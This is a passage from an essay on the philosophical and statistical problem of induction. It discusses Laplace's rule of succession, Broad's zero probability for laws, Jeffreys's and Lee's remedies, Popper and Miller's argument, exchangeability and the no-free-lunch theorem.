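We can say how fast this happens for a large class of priors. Suppose that someone's prior for θ is nowhere more than ten times as dense as it is anywhere else. Replacing the uniform prior with theirs then changes the odds on any claim about θ by at most a factor of ten. After 300 white swans, the uniform prior gives odds of about 20 to 1 that θ is above 0.99, so this person's odds are at least about 2 to 1. After a thousand, the uniform prior gives odds of about 23,000 to 1, and theirs are at least 2,300 to 1.

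The Beta(1,2) prior falls to zero as θ approaches 1, so it lies outside the class. It still leads to a high probability for values near 1, but more slowly. The probability that θ exceeds 0.99 reaches 95 per cent after 298 white swans with the uniform prior and after 471 with the Beta(1,2) prior.

This is the best reply a Bayesian can give to someone who finds the uniform prior arbitrary, and it also helps Yang. If his confidence is close to 100 per cent, people with many different priors will agree that θ is probably in the interval, and he doesn't have to show that the uniform prior is the right one. It doesn't support the 45.8 per cent he recommends to the turkey, because at that stage the figure still depends heavily on the prior.

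Agreement also requires each person to have initially given some probability to the values of θ that the evidence favours. Someone who was certain from the start that θ is one half gave no probability to any other value, so no run of swans will change their predictions. Those predictions are the same as those of someone who gives every sequence the same probability. All of these calculations also assume that θ is the same for every swan.

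Other people learn, but too slowly, such as those who use a very large k in Johnson's formula. For any two people who rule out no value of θ, enough swans will bring their predictions as close together as we like. But no number of swans is enough for every such pair, so however many we have seen, some pairs would need more.

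## From a high probability to a law without exceptions

With a uniform prior, someone who has seen 10,000 sunrises should give a probability of 0.9999 to another one tomorrow. For the sun to rise on both of the next two days, it has to rise tomorrow and then, with 10,001 sunrises on record, rise again. Each further day brings in another factor from the rule of succession. After n successes and no failures, the probability that the next m trials all succeed is therefore

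(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

since each denominator except the last cancels the numerator after it. If m equals n, this is about one half, however long the record is. After 10,000 sunrises, the probability of another 10,000 in a row is about 0.5, and the probability of another million is about 0.01. As m grows without limit, the probability falls to zero. A good estimate for tomorrow therefore gives no support to "always".

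### Broad's zero

The English philosopher C. D. Broad (1918), in *On the Relation between Induction and Probability*, worked out what this means for laws of nature. He had hoped that probability would do more to justify them. Arguing from "all observed crows are black" to "all crows are black" is a fallacy, and he thought no extra premise about the uniformity of nature could repair it. But concluding that the law is highly probable given the observations is not a fallacy. He wrote that "Hume would be right if it were not for the laws of probability".

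He then asked how probable a law could become. A bag holds N counters, and every possible number of white ones is equally probable. Someone draws n of them without putting any back, and all are white. As with Prevost and L'Huilier's urn, the next is white with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), but the probability that all N are white is

(n + 1)/(N + 1)

To be 95 per cent sure that all the counters in a bag are the same colour, someone must draw about 95 per cent of them. That is possible with a bag, but nobody can inspect 95 per cent of all the crows that have lived or ever will. If there are a billion crows and someone has seen a thousand, all black, the probability that every crow is black is about one in a million.

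Even this is too generous, Broad argued, because it assumes that every crow was equally likely to be observed. Suppose there are 1,000 crows, 500 alive today and 500 not yet hatched, and someone has checked all the living ones and found them black. The formula gives a probability of about one half that all 1,000 are black. But if the living crows are no evidence about the others, every number of black crows from 0 to 500 is equally probable among the unhatched, and the probability of the law drops to 1/501. Hume's question was precisely whether the living crows are evidence about the unhatched ones. Broad (1920), in *The Relation between Induction and Probability*, concluded that strong belief in a law needs some further premise about nature, because the laws of probability are not enough.

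### A probability of exactly 100 per cent

Yang faces the same difficulty, because he translates the law as the claim that θ is exactly 1. His posterior probability for that value is 1 − 1ⁿ⁺¹, which is zero for every n. Observing more swans does not help, because the prior assigned zero probability to every single value of θ, and Bayes's theorem cannot raise a probability of zero.

A zero probability that θ is exactly 1 also has the unwelcome consequence that θ is certain to be less than 1. In an example from *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), someone with a uniform prior who has seen a million ravens, all black, is still certain that not all ravens are black. Yang avoids stating such a result only because he never applies his measure to a single value.

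He might do better not to translate "all swans are white" as θ = 1. Broad (1944), in *Hr. von Wright on the Logic of Induction*, distinguished "100 per cent of an endless series" from "every member of it". One black swan in an endless series of white ones would leave the long-run share of white swans at 100 per cent. In a finite population, by contrast, all the swans might be white even though θ is a little below 1. If θ is 0.999999 and there will only ever be 100,000 swans, there is a 90 per cent chance that every one will be white. The law therefore has a positive probability in a finite population, Broad's (n + 1)/(N + 1), though it is usually tiny.

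*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* describes two solutions: settle for "nearly all", or give θ = 1 a prior probability above zero. Yang's intervals already amount to the first, which is enough for many purposes. Someone buying a loaf, for example, needs to know only about that loaf. But settling for "nearly all" gives up the claim that Yang set out to support.

### Jeffreys gives the law a head start

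*J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) traces how Broad's result led the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, after whom the prior with k = 1/2 is named, to give the general law a prior probability of its own. As Jeffreys later recalled the problem, a general rule would not become highly probable "until nearly the whole of the class had been sampled".

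In the version he published in 1939, half of the prior probability goes to θ = 1 and the other half is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the law is true, n white swans in a row are certain. If it is not, their probability is 1/(n + 1), the average of θⁿ over the uniform part. Each white record therefore multiplies the odds on the law as follows:

odds after n white swans = prior odds × (n + 1)

If the law starts at even odds, its probability after n white swans and no exceptions is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Laplace gave the same figure for the next sunrise, but here it is the probability that no exception will ever occur. The probability that the *next* swan is white rises to 1 − 1/(n + 2)². The table compares the two priors.

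| White swans seen | Prior | Next one white | Next n all white | All white, always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Uniform | 0.917 | 0.524 | 0 |
| 10 | Jeffreys's half on the law | 0.993 | 0.960 | 0.917 |
| 100 | Uniform | 0.990 | 0.502 | 0 |
| 100 | Jeffreys's half on the law | 0.9999 | 0.995 | 0.990 |

A prior probability of one half for the law is hard to defend as a neutral starting point. Someone who begins with odds of 999 to 1 against the law needs 998 white swans just to reach even odds. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) describes a more symmetrical prior that Jeffreys also considered, which gives "all swans are white" and "no swans are white" equal probability. If each gets a quarter and the rest is spread evenly over the other possible numbers of white swans in a large population, ten white swans give the law a probability of about 0.85 instead of 0.92. Costa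 objects that Jeffreys repaired "the arithmetic but not the logic", and that no one can learn from the data how much probability to set aside.

The factor of n + 1 is also less impressive than it looks, because it compares the law with a uniform prior, which gives most of its weight to frequent exceptions. Suppose instead that the other half of the prior is spread evenly between 0.99 and 1, to represent "nearly all swans are white". A hundred white swans then multiply the odds on the law by just 1.6, and raise its probability from 0.5 to about 0.61. The same observations that are strong evidence against frequent exceptions are only weak evidence against rare ones.

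One response is to base the prior on simplicity. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) defends a "universal prior", which gives more weight to hypotheses that can be specified by shorter computer programs. The value 1 is very easy to specify, so the law starts with a probability above zero and evidence can confirm it. This is less arbitrary than choosing one half by hand. Still, expecting simple laws to hold for unobserved cases already assumes something about those cases, and Hume would ask what justifies that assumption.

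### Complete confidence

Jeffreys's prior lets a law come as close to certainty as we like, but never reach it. In *Resolving the Induction Problem* (2020, revised 2025), the statistician Youngjo Lee wants to go further, because he thinks it would be a scandal for science if no finite amount of data could lead anyone to accept a law. For laws, he replaces probability with "confidence", a measure that is not a probability.

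Lee's confidence that the failure rate, 1 − θ, is at most u is the probability of seeing at least as many failures as we have seen if the rate were exactly u. With one failure in ten trials, his confidence that the rate is at most 0.1 is the probability of at least one failure at that rate, which is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. With no failures, it is the probability of at least zero failures, which is 1 for every u, including zero. Lee's method therefore gives complete confidence that the failure rate is exactly zero, and so that the law holds. This happens after any unbroken run of successes, even a run of one, and a single failure reduces confidence in the law to zero.

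The sudden drop is deliberate. Someone who gives a law a probability of 1 can't revise that probability with Bayes's theorem, because when an exception turns up the formula divides zero by zero. Lee recalculates confidence from the whole record each time, so he can accept a law completely and later reject it.

The result depends on counting failures. If we count successes instead, the same method gives a confidence of uⁿ that θ is at most u, for any u up to 1, and zero confidence that θ is exactly 1. Lee works through this version in an appendix and rejects it because it supports the law no better than Laplace's method did. That is a reason to prefer counting failures if we want to be able to accept laws. But both versions use the same observations of swans, and switching from successes to failures raises the confidence in the law from zero to complete.

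Lee's method has a drawback even if we count failures. If θ is 0.99, the law is false, but ten trials will all succeed about 90 per cent of the time, and each time the method will lead us to be completely confident in the law. With 500 trials this happens less than 1 per cent of the time. The table gives the figures for other values.

| True value of θ | False law accepted after 10 trials | after 100 | after 500 |
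|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Lee admits that for values such as 0.99 the coverage of his intervals can fall well short of the stated 95 per cent in small samples. With ten trials, it is below 10 per cent.

He replies that the measure is consistent, meaning that it converges to the right answer as the number of trials grows. If the law is true, confidence is 1 from the start and stays there. If θ is below 1, a failure will eventually occur and confidence will drop to zero for good. He regards complete confidence as an *estimate* of whether the law is true, which can be wrong. On this view, the doomed bird in Russell's story (a chicken in Lee's version) had a bad estimate, which the surviving chickens can correct.

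This reply is mathematically correct, but it has the same weakness as Yang's appeal to the law of large numbers. Every row of the table eventually goes to zero, but nobody with a finite record knows which row they are in. Lee says that complete confidence after more trials is more convincing because it carries less risk. But then we have to judge the strength of the evidence by the risk, which is what people wanted to use the confidence for. Hume asked what we learn from a hundred instances that we do not learn from one, and Lee's confidence in the law is the same after both.

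Costa objects that Lee has given us a rule for acting rather than a reason to believe. He reads complete confidence as "act as if the law were true until something contradicts it", which he says "replaces epistemology with policy". He also points out that the ratio of confidence in the law to confidence in its denial is infinite after one success only because Lee's construction puts all the confidence on θ = 1.

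Lee would not accept this description, since he offers confidence as a guide to belief as well as to action. But his remarks on betting suggest that confidence is incomplete even as a guide to action. He thinks someone with complete confidence in a law should still turn down a bet that gains them nothing if the law holds and costs them a fortune if it fails, because the estimate might be wrong. To decide which bets to take, they would need to know how likely the estimate is to be wrong, and they can't learn that from the confidence of 1.

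Costa's alternative conflicts with his own rule that we should never give an empirical hypothesis a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because no evidence could then change that probability. He keeps Laplace's figure for the next sunrise, which comes from a prior that gives "the sun will always rise" a probability of exactly 0. To follow his rule, he would have to give the law a prior probability above 0, as Jeffreys did, and say how large it should be.

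### Rival laws that fit the same swans

Even if everyone agrees to set aside some prior probability for laws, they still have to decide which laws get it. Popper's "shattering" result about the swans of Raleigh also applies to this choice. Masrani (2021), in *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction*, restates the result with the rival law "all swans are violet except in Austria where they are white", and concludes that probabilistic induction is impossible.

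The mathematics is right, but the conclusion is too strong. Suppose the ordinary law starts with a probability of 0.4 and the Austrian one with 0.1, and the remaining 0.5 is spread evenly over θ, as in Jeffreys's prior. After 99 white swans in Austria, the probabilities are about 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01. The ratio between the two laws is still four to one, but the evidence has almost eliminated the view that swans come in mixed colours, which a Bayesian can call learning from experience.

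The evidence can't be what makes the ordinary law more probable than the Austrian one. Martin and colleagues repeat Popper's example from physics, in which the evidence available in 1917 fitted Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravitation equally well. Anyone who then preferred one of them on Bayesian grounds did so because of their prior. Jeffreys's (n + 1)/(n + 2) is high because his prior leaves out rivals like "all emeralds are grue", which differ from the ordinary law only in what they predict about the future. If he had divided the prior probability of one half equally between "always white" and "white until next year, then violet", neither could have reached a probability above one half while all the evidence came from this year.

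### Does evidence support anything beyond itself?

Popper made a more radical attack with the philosopher David Miller in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability* (Popper and Miller, 1983), published in *Nature*. They accepted that evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis, but argued that the increase is never inductive.

Let h be a hypothesis and e some evidence. Logically, h amounts to the conjunction of "h or e" and "h or not e". The statement "h or e" follows from e, so anyone who knows e can deduce it. Popper and Miller took "h or not e" to be the part of h that goes beyond the evidence, because it is the weakest statement that yields h when added to e. Measure the support that e gives to a statement by the increase in its probability when we learn e. The support for h is then exactly the sum of the support for the two parts, and the support for "h or not e"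 works out as

−(1 − P(e)) × (1 − P(h | e))

This can never be positive. So, they argued, evidence counts against the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence, unless one of the two factors is zero. Any remaining support must come from the part that we could have deduced from the evidence.

For example, with two swans and a uniform prior, the probability that both are white is 1/3, and it rises to 2/3 once the first turns out white. Here h is "both are white" and e is "the first is white". The statement "h or e" is equivalent to e, and its probability rises from 1/2 to 1. The statement "h or not e" means "if the first is white, so is the second", and its probability falls from 5/6 to 2/3. The two changes, 1/2 and −1/6, add up to the increase of 1/3 for h.

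The conditional is true if both swans are white or if the first is not white. Seeing that the first is white rules out the latter case, so the conditional becomes less probable, even though the same observation ought to make us more ready to expect a second white swan.

Most critics reply that "h or not e" is the wrong way to pick out what goes beyond the evidence. The claim we care about is that the second swan is white. We can't deduce this from the colour of the first swan, yet its probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3. As Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* explains, many consequences of a hypothesis follow only from its two parts together. "The second swan is white" is one of these, so Popper and Miller's division of h leaves it out of both parts.

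Popper and Miller answered in 1987 that such examples never show positive support without some deductive connection. For instance, "the first swan is white" and "the second swan is white" both entail "at least one of them is white". Intellectual Mathematics regards this as changing the subject, since the critics had questioned their account of what goes beyond the evidence. The standard is also strange, because it allows evidence to count as inductive only when it cannot support the hypothesis. *Deduction, Induction and Probabilistic Support* points out that a hypothesis h and evidence e are free of any deductive connection, in Popper and Miller's sense, only if h must be true whenever e is false. Learning e can then only remove cases in which h was certain, so it cannot make h more probable.

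In another reply, *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, Eells (1988) accepts the division but denies that the support for "h or e" is purely deductive, comparing two cases with the same logical relations but different prior probabilities.

| Statement | Case A, before and after learning e | Case B, before and after learning e |
|---|---|---|
| h | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.7 to 0.6 |
| h or e | 0.7 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
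| h or not e | 0.8 to 0.6 | 0.8 to 0.6 |

In Case A the evidence supports h, and in Case B it counts against h. The probability of "h or not e" falls by the same amount in both cases, so the difference must come from "h or e". But e entails "h or e" in both cases, and entailment does not come in degrees. Logic explains why the probability of "h or e" ends at 1, but how far it rises depends on its prior probability. Eells therefore counts the size of the rise as inductive support.

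These replies leave the arithmetic of the proof standing but take away its conclusion.

### Possibility instead of probability

Martin and colleagues take Popper and Miller's objections more seriously than most do. For hypotheses, they replace ordinary probability with a possibility measure, which requires no prior.

To find the possibility of a particular value of θ, they suppose it is the true value and calculate how often samples would fit it no better than the actual data do. They measure fit by dividing the probability of the data under that value by their probability under the best-fitting value. After ten white swans out of ten, θ = 0.9 has a possibility of about 0.42, values below 0.733 have a possibility of no more than 0.05, and every value from about 0.963 to 1 has a possibility of 1. This method guarantees that, in the long run, the true value receives a possibility of 0.05 or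 less in at most 5 per cent of samples.

The possibility of a claim about a range of values is the *highest* possibility of any value in the range, whereas a probability would add up contributions from all of them. Martin and colleagues see this as a safeguard, because a Bayesian can make a claim probable by combining many values that each fit the data only moderately well, but such values cannot give the claim a high possibility. Each claim also has a lower probability, which is 1 minus the possibility of its denial. The lower probability measures positive support, and the possibility measures how far the data leave the claim open. After ten white swans, the claim that θ is above 0.9 has a possibility of 1 and a lower probability of about 0.58, while Yang gives it a probability of 68.6 per cent. The lower probability that θ is above 0.99 is still zero, and remains so until the 37th white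 swan.

After any unbroken run of white swans, the law has a possibility of 1 and a lower probability of 0. Some value just below 1 also has a possibility of 1, so the denial of the law remains fully possible. This lower probability of 0 is less troubling than Broad's zero. It means only that the data have not yet ruled out the alternatives, whereas a probability of zero under a uniform prior means certainty that the law is false. Still, no finite number of white swans will raise the lower probability above 0, which will disappoint anyone who hoped that a long record would support the law.

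The method also answers Popper's objections less well than it might seem to. It assigns no prior ranking to two laws that both fit the evidence, so the evidence can't leave such a ranking unchanged. But if both laws are basic hypotheses of the model and both entail the evidence, both get a possibility of 1, and the evidence still doesn't favour either. Martin and colleagues prove that the lower probability of "h or not e" can rise where a Bayesian's probability would fall. But they start from complete ignorance, where this lower probability is zero and so can't fall. After learning e, they also treat the statement as equivalent to h, which gives it whatever support h has.

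To get a single number for the sunrise problem, they choose the estimate whose worst expected squared error is smallest, where the worst case is taken over all the probability distributions that the possibility measure allows. After one sunrise this estimate is about 0.69, compared with 0.67 from Laplace's rule and 0.75 from the rule based on Jeffreys's k = 1/2 prior. After two it is 0.75, exactly the same as Laplace's. It never reaches 1, because an estimate of 1 would have a large expected error if the true probability were one of the lower values that the data still allow. A different way of penalising errors could give a different number, so this estimate also depends on a choice, though not on a prior.

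Martin and colleagues treat their estimate as a prediction for the next sunrise because conditions in their model can't change between trials.

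## The assumption that the probability stays fixed

All the estimates so far, with or without a prior, assume that θ is the same in observed and future trials. Putting each ball back keeps θ fixed for an urn, but nothing ensures that the probability of bread nourishing us stays fixed.

Yang calls this constancy "identity" and admits that nobody can prove it, but he thinks he assumes very little. He assumes only that the probability that an apple is an apple doesn't change. That probability can be below 100 per cent, so the apple may still turn into a rabbit.

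The assumption that the probability stays fixed is compatible with rare surprises. If every apple has a one in a million chance of becoming a rabbit, an apple will occasionally become one, and the assumption still holds. It fails if apples reliably stay apples until next Tuesday and half of them become rabbits after that. Such a jump is a change in the course of nature, which Hume said we can always conceive. The assumption is therefore still a uniformity principle, but one about probabilities instead of outcomes.

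In his practical defence, Yang contrasts the apple with a shooting star. Someone sees the star and tells a friend, who looks up too late to check the report, and both soon lose interest. An apple looks the same to both of them at every glance, so they can talk about it and agree to eat it. This explains why people take an interest in things that stay the same. But when they decide what to rely on tomorrow, they know only which things have stayed the same so far.

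### The chicken and the farmer

Yang's example of a turkey that dies at Thanksgiving comes from an earlier example about a chicken. In *The Problems of Philosophy*, Russell (1912) describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. He concludes that the chicken would have benefited from "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature".

After 60 feedings, Yang calculates a 45.8 per cent chance that the feeding probability is above 0.99. The same posterior distribution gives a probability of 61/62, or about 0.984, that the bird will be fed the next morning. By his own method, the death he finds unsurprising had a probability of 1 in 62.

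The low figure also depends on the bird being killed after only a few feedings. After 300 feedings, Yang's formula gives 95.1 per cent confidence that the probability of being fed is above 0.99, and after a thousand it gives over 99.99 per cent. The farmer can still kill the bird the next morning. If he planned from the start to do it on day 301, the probability of a feeding was 1 for 300 days and then 0, even though the bird's confidence had risen with each meal.

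Yang adds that a cow with ten years on the farm would expect the turkey to die at Thanksgiving. The cow does better because it counts Thanksgivings instead of mornings, which is the kind of refinement Russell had in mind. If a turkey has died at all ten, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 11/12 that one will die at the next. But the cow has to assume that the eleventh year will be like the other ten, and it will be wrong if the farmer gives up turkeys.

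Estimates in medicine can fail in the same way. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) describes a statistical model that predicts patients' outcomes. It predicts well for patients like those used to build it, but less accurately once the hospital starts to serve a different area, with a different mix of mild and severe cases. No check on the earlier patients could have revealed this in advance.

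### A demon with a coin

Yang tests his assumption with a thought experiment in which a demon like Descartes's wants to destroy our belief in fixed probabilities. The demon lets someone toss a fair coin for a while and then secretly raises the probability of heads to 0.6. When heads make up 55 per cent of all tosses so far, the demon lowers the probability to 0.4. When the share has fallen to 45 per cent, it raises the probability to 0.6 again, and it repeats this cycle for ever.

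Each full phase has to be longer than the one before, because a longer record takes more tosses to shift. Suppose there have been N tosses with a share of 0.45, and the demon now needs M more tosses at 0.6 to bring the share up to 0.55. Then, ignoring chance fluctuations,

0.45N + 0.6M = 0.55(N + M)

which gives M = 2N. The total number of tosses therefore triples. The way down works the same, and only the first move, from 0.5 to 0.55, is shorter. The table starts with 1,500 fair tosses and gives the interval that contains θ with a posterior probability of 95 per cent, using a uniform prior.

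| Probability of heads in this phase | Total tosses at the end | Share of heads | 95% interval for θ | Probability of heads on the next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 0.50 | 0.475–0.525 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 3,000 | 0.55 | 0.532–0.568 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 9,000 | 0.45 | 0.440–0.460 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 27,000 | 0.55 | 0.544–0.556 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 81,000 | 0.45 | 0.447–0.453 | 0.6 |

After 9,000 tosses, the interval runs from 0.44 to 0.46, but the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.6. By 81,000 tosses, the interval is a third as wide but misses by just as much. This is consistent with Bernoulli's theorem, which applies only if θ stays fixed. The first interval does contain the average probability of heads over the first 9,000 tosses, which was 0.45, but that average doesn't help someone betting on toss 9,001.

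The share of heads never settles on one value, so the coin has no long-run frequency either. Reichenbach's defence of the observed-frequency rule applies only when a long-run frequency exists.

Yang thinks the demon would fail anyway. The early phases are too short for anyone to rely on, and once the phases are long, people will notice that the current probability is 0.6 or 0.4 and act on it. In the phase that starts after 9,000 tosses, a gambler who bets on whichever side came up more often in the last hundred tosses will soon be betting on heads, because a hundred tosses with a 0.6 probability of heads produce more heads than tails about 97 per cent of the time. This gambler will win nearly 60 per cent of the bets in that phase. A gambler who goes by the whole record will bet on tails for the first 4,500 tosses, a quarter of the phase, and will win only 55 per cent.

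We can often cope with a changing probability by giving recent cases more weight, but this works only because the demon rarely switches. Another demon could also watch the last hundred tosses, and set the probability of heads to 0.4 whenever they contain more heads than tails, and to 0.6 otherwise. The gambler would then win only about 40 per cent of the time.

Yang also says that a patient observer would notice the cycle itself, which he calls identity in a broader sense. He compares it to the way apples go from fresh to wrinkled to rotten, a pattern of change that stays the same. The demon's cycle is hard to learn, though, because evidence about it comes slowly. After 6.6 million tosses, the observer has seen only nine phases end. To predict when the next one will end, they also have to assume that the demon will keep to its pattern.

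For more complicated demons, Yang relies on his practical point that people ignore changes they can't master. But people can't ignore a change in whether bread nourishes the way a gambler can ignore a coin. Yang concedes that all the laws of physics we know may be constants that a demon has arranged within a single phase. If so, people will do well by relying on them until the phase ends. Hume would agree, but he would ask what reason people have to think the phase won't end tomorrow.

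### Symmetry in place of a fixed probability

De Finetti didn't think there were any physical probabilities to stay fixed. In the 1930s he showed that people can reason as if there were, as long as their beliefs have a symmetry now called exchangeability. Someone's beliefs about a series of trials are exchangeable if the order of the outcomes makes no difference to their joint probability. For three swans, white-white-black, white-black-white and black-white-white must be equally probable.

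De Finetti's theorem covers series that could go on without end. If someone's beliefs about such a series are exchangeable, there is exactly one prior μ over the values of θ for which

P(a particular sequence with s successes in n trials) = ∫ θˢ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dμ(θ)

The right-hand side is the average of θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ over the values of θ from 0 to 1, weighted by μ. Someone who believed in a fixed but unknown probability, and had μ as their prior for it, would calculate the same average, but the theorem requires a person to have opinions only about swans, not about such a probability.

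For example, someone might give a probability of 1/3 to two white swans, 1/3 to two black ones, and 1/6 to each mixed order. The first swan then has a probability of 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 of being white. If it is white, the second has a probability of (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3 of being white too, which is the value Laplace's rule gives, although this calculation doesn't use θ.

The series has to be open-ended. If someone draws both balls from an urn that holds one white and one black, the two orders are equally probable, so their beliefs about the draws are exchangeable. But after drawing a white ball, they are certain the next is black, which is the reverse of learning by induction. These beliefs can't extend to a third draw and stay exchangeable, because every pair of draws would have to differ in color, and two of any three balls must match.

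In *Grades of Inductive Skepticism*, Skyrms (2014) argues that nobody with exchangeable beliefs can be a thorough sceptic about induction, because they have to be certain that the share of successes will settle down in the long run and that their own predictions will approach it. They may still learn nothing from the record. Someone who considers every sequence equally probable has exchangeable beliefs, but is certain from the start that the long-run share is one half. To learn from any record, a person also needs a prior that gives some probability to every interval of values between 0 and 1, however short. Skyrms calls such priors "skeptical" because they presume no knowledge of θ, and notes that they all lead to predictions close to the observed share once there is enough data.

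Someone with exchangeable beliefs who started from a uniform prior would give heads a probability of about 0.45 after seeing 4,050 heads in 9,000 tosses of the demon's coin. With the same total, their estimate would be the same whether the last hundred tosses contained 40 heads or 60, because their beliefs ignore order. So they can't use the evidence that Yang expects people to notice. They were also certain beforehand that the share of heads would converge, so they gave the demon's coin a probability of zero.

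Ignoring the order of outcomes can be unreasonable. In *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, Schwarz imagines that a coin's first 20 tosses alternate perfectly between heads and tails, ending with tails. He would expect heads next, but exchangeability requires the same prediction as after ten heads and ten tails in any other order. With a uniform prior, the predicted probability of heads is one half. Suppose someone had initially given perfect alternation a probability of 1 in 100, and the rest to the uniform prior. The uniform prior gives this exact sequence a probability of 10! × 10!/21!, or about 1 in 3.9 million, whereas alternation makes it certain, so the odds in favour of alternation are now about 39,000 to 1.

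Weaker symmetries can deal with some of these cases. Under one such symmetry, two sequences are equally probable if they start the same way and contain the same number of each kind of step, such as from heads to tails. A person with these beliefs can learn what usually follows what. In the 20 tosses, heads followed all nine tails that had a toss after them, so Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 10/11 next. Skyrms discusses a more general symmetry, called stationarity, in which the probability of any pattern doesn't depend on when it starts. Someone whose beliefs are stationary must still be certain that the share of heads will settle down, so they too rule out the demon.

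Schwarz thinks reasonable beliefs have none of these symmetries, because a reasonable person takes seriously fixed chances, simple patterns and other processes. He suggests that such a person might set aside a list of simple patterns and treat the remaining possibilities as exchangeable.

### Whose symmetry?

Exchangeability is easier to check than identity because people can examine their own beliefs to see whether the order of observations matters to them, but can't inspect the future to see whether θ has changed. If order doesn't matter to them and their prior isn't dogmatic, they can't consistently deny that past swans are a guide to future ones. Skyrms thinks the logic of consistent belief can dispel the doubts of sceptics who are already committed to what they question. He considers the absolute sceptic unanswerable, since nobody has to believe that there will be a future.

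Answering Hume's challenge requires explaining why anyone should have exchangeable beliefs. In *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*, Schwarz imagines someone who is confident that they will see 100 black ravens and then a white one. After seeing 100 black ravens, this person expects the next one to be white. They have broken no rule of probability, but their beliefs aren't exchangeable.

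If we used that against them, they could find a symmetry of their own. Schwarz calls a raven "blight" if it is one of the first hundred and black, or a later one and white. This works like "grue". After seeing 100 black ravens, all of them blight, someone with exchangeable beliefs about blight and a uniform prior will give a probability of 101/102 that the next is blight, and so white. Both parties project the past into the future, and differ only in which pattern they expect to continue.

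Schwarz suspects Skyrms would say that each is irrational only from the other's point of view, and Schwarz thinks this gives in to the sceptic. He sees a practical reason for people to have exchangeable beliefs. A thousand ravens can be black or white in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different sequences, a number with 302 digits, and nobody could keep track of a separate probability for each. Someone with exchangeable beliefs needs only a few numbers to describe their prior for θ. That may help to explain the habit Hume called custom, but exchangeable beliefs about blight would also save memory.

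Exchangeability restates the uniformity principle more than it supports it. If the order of the swans makes no difference, we can swap any swan we have seen with one we haven't. This assumption treats observed and unobserved cases alike, and Hume asked what reason we have to do that.

### A logic that needs a premise

Howson (2000), in *Hume's Problem*, accepts this conclusion and tries to make it less disturbing. He sees the laws of probability as a kind of logic. Deductive logic determines what follows from an argument's premises but can't supply them. Likewise, in his view, the laws of probability can't determine what we should believe before we have any evidence. A person's priors are the premises, and they always include an assumption about unobserved cases.

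Before settling on this view, Howson considers how close the laws of probability come to refuting Hume on their own. If a hypothesis H entails some evidence E, and neither has a prior probability of 0 or 1, then

P(H | E) = P(H) / P(E)

This is greater than P(H) because P(H) is divided by a number less than 1, so every successful prediction supports the hypothesis. It also follows that if a law has any prior probability above zero, a long enough run of successes will bring the probability of the next one as close to 1 as we like.

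The same reasoning even seems to solve Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. Suppose we assign a prior probability of 1/2 to the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, 1/4 to the hypothesis that they are blue from the second one examined onwards, 1/8 to blue from the third, and so on. After ten green emeralds, the probability that all are green is about 0.998.

This result depends on the priors. Suppose we swap the priors for "all green" and "blue from the eleventh onwards", the second of which was 1/2,048. After the same ten emeralds, the probability that the next one is *blue* is about 0.998. If the eleventh is green, "blue from the eleventh onwards" is refuted, and in time "all green" will overtake any rival that is false. But no fixed number of emeralds is enough to ensure this for every choice of priors.

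Howson points out that we cannot give every infinite sequence of green and blue a probability above zero so that evidence could support any of them. At most two incompatible hypotheses can have a probability of at least 1/2, at most ten can have at least 1/10, and so on, so we could put all the hypotheses with a probability above zero into a numbered list. There are too many infinite sequences for any such list, so nearly all of them must get zero. We make an inductive assumption when we choose which ones get more.

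Starting with no expectation that the future will resemble the past is also an assumption. Popper thought that, before we have any evidence, we should treat the outcomes of different trials as independent, because anything else would build in a principle of induction. Howson replies that independence is just as substantial a claim. Someone who says that a thousand nourishing loaves don't change the probability that the next will nourish has taken a position on how loaves are related, so the sceptic can't claim that this position is neutral.

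Howson's view fits much of Yang's argument. If θ is fixed and the prior is uniform, Yang's calculations are correct, and someone who accepts those premises ought to accept the result. Howson thinks no inductive argument can do more than this. But he also concludes that "Hume was right", whereas Yang presents his argument as a solution to Hume's problem.

de Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, doubts that Howson's logic can deliver even this much. She takes him to be asking how people should revise their view of the world when they meet new cases, and argues that his answer, updating by Bayes's theorem, fails by his own lights. There is at least a gap to fill. Consistency governs the beliefs someone has at one time. Before looking at any ravens, they may think a white one improbable *given* 100 black ones, and then change their mind on seeing the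 black ones. To rule this out, we need a further rule that people stick to their earlier conditional probabilities. According to Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, Howson didn't regard that rule as a core principle of the Bayesian approach.

### No free lunch

Computer scientists have reached a similar conclusion about machines that learn from data. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of a bowl of oatmeal that may or may not be tasty. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. There are eight possible histories and 128 methods of prediction. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two in another three, and three in the last.

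For any method and any pattern of right and wrong guesses, such as right, wrong, right, exactly one history produces that pattern, because we can work out how the oatmeal tasted each day from the guess and whether it was right. The eight patterns therefore correspond one-to-one with the eight histories, whichever method we use. If all the histories are equally probable, every method is wrong half the time on average. This is the no-free-lunch theorem for prediction, and versions of it hold for other kinds of learning.

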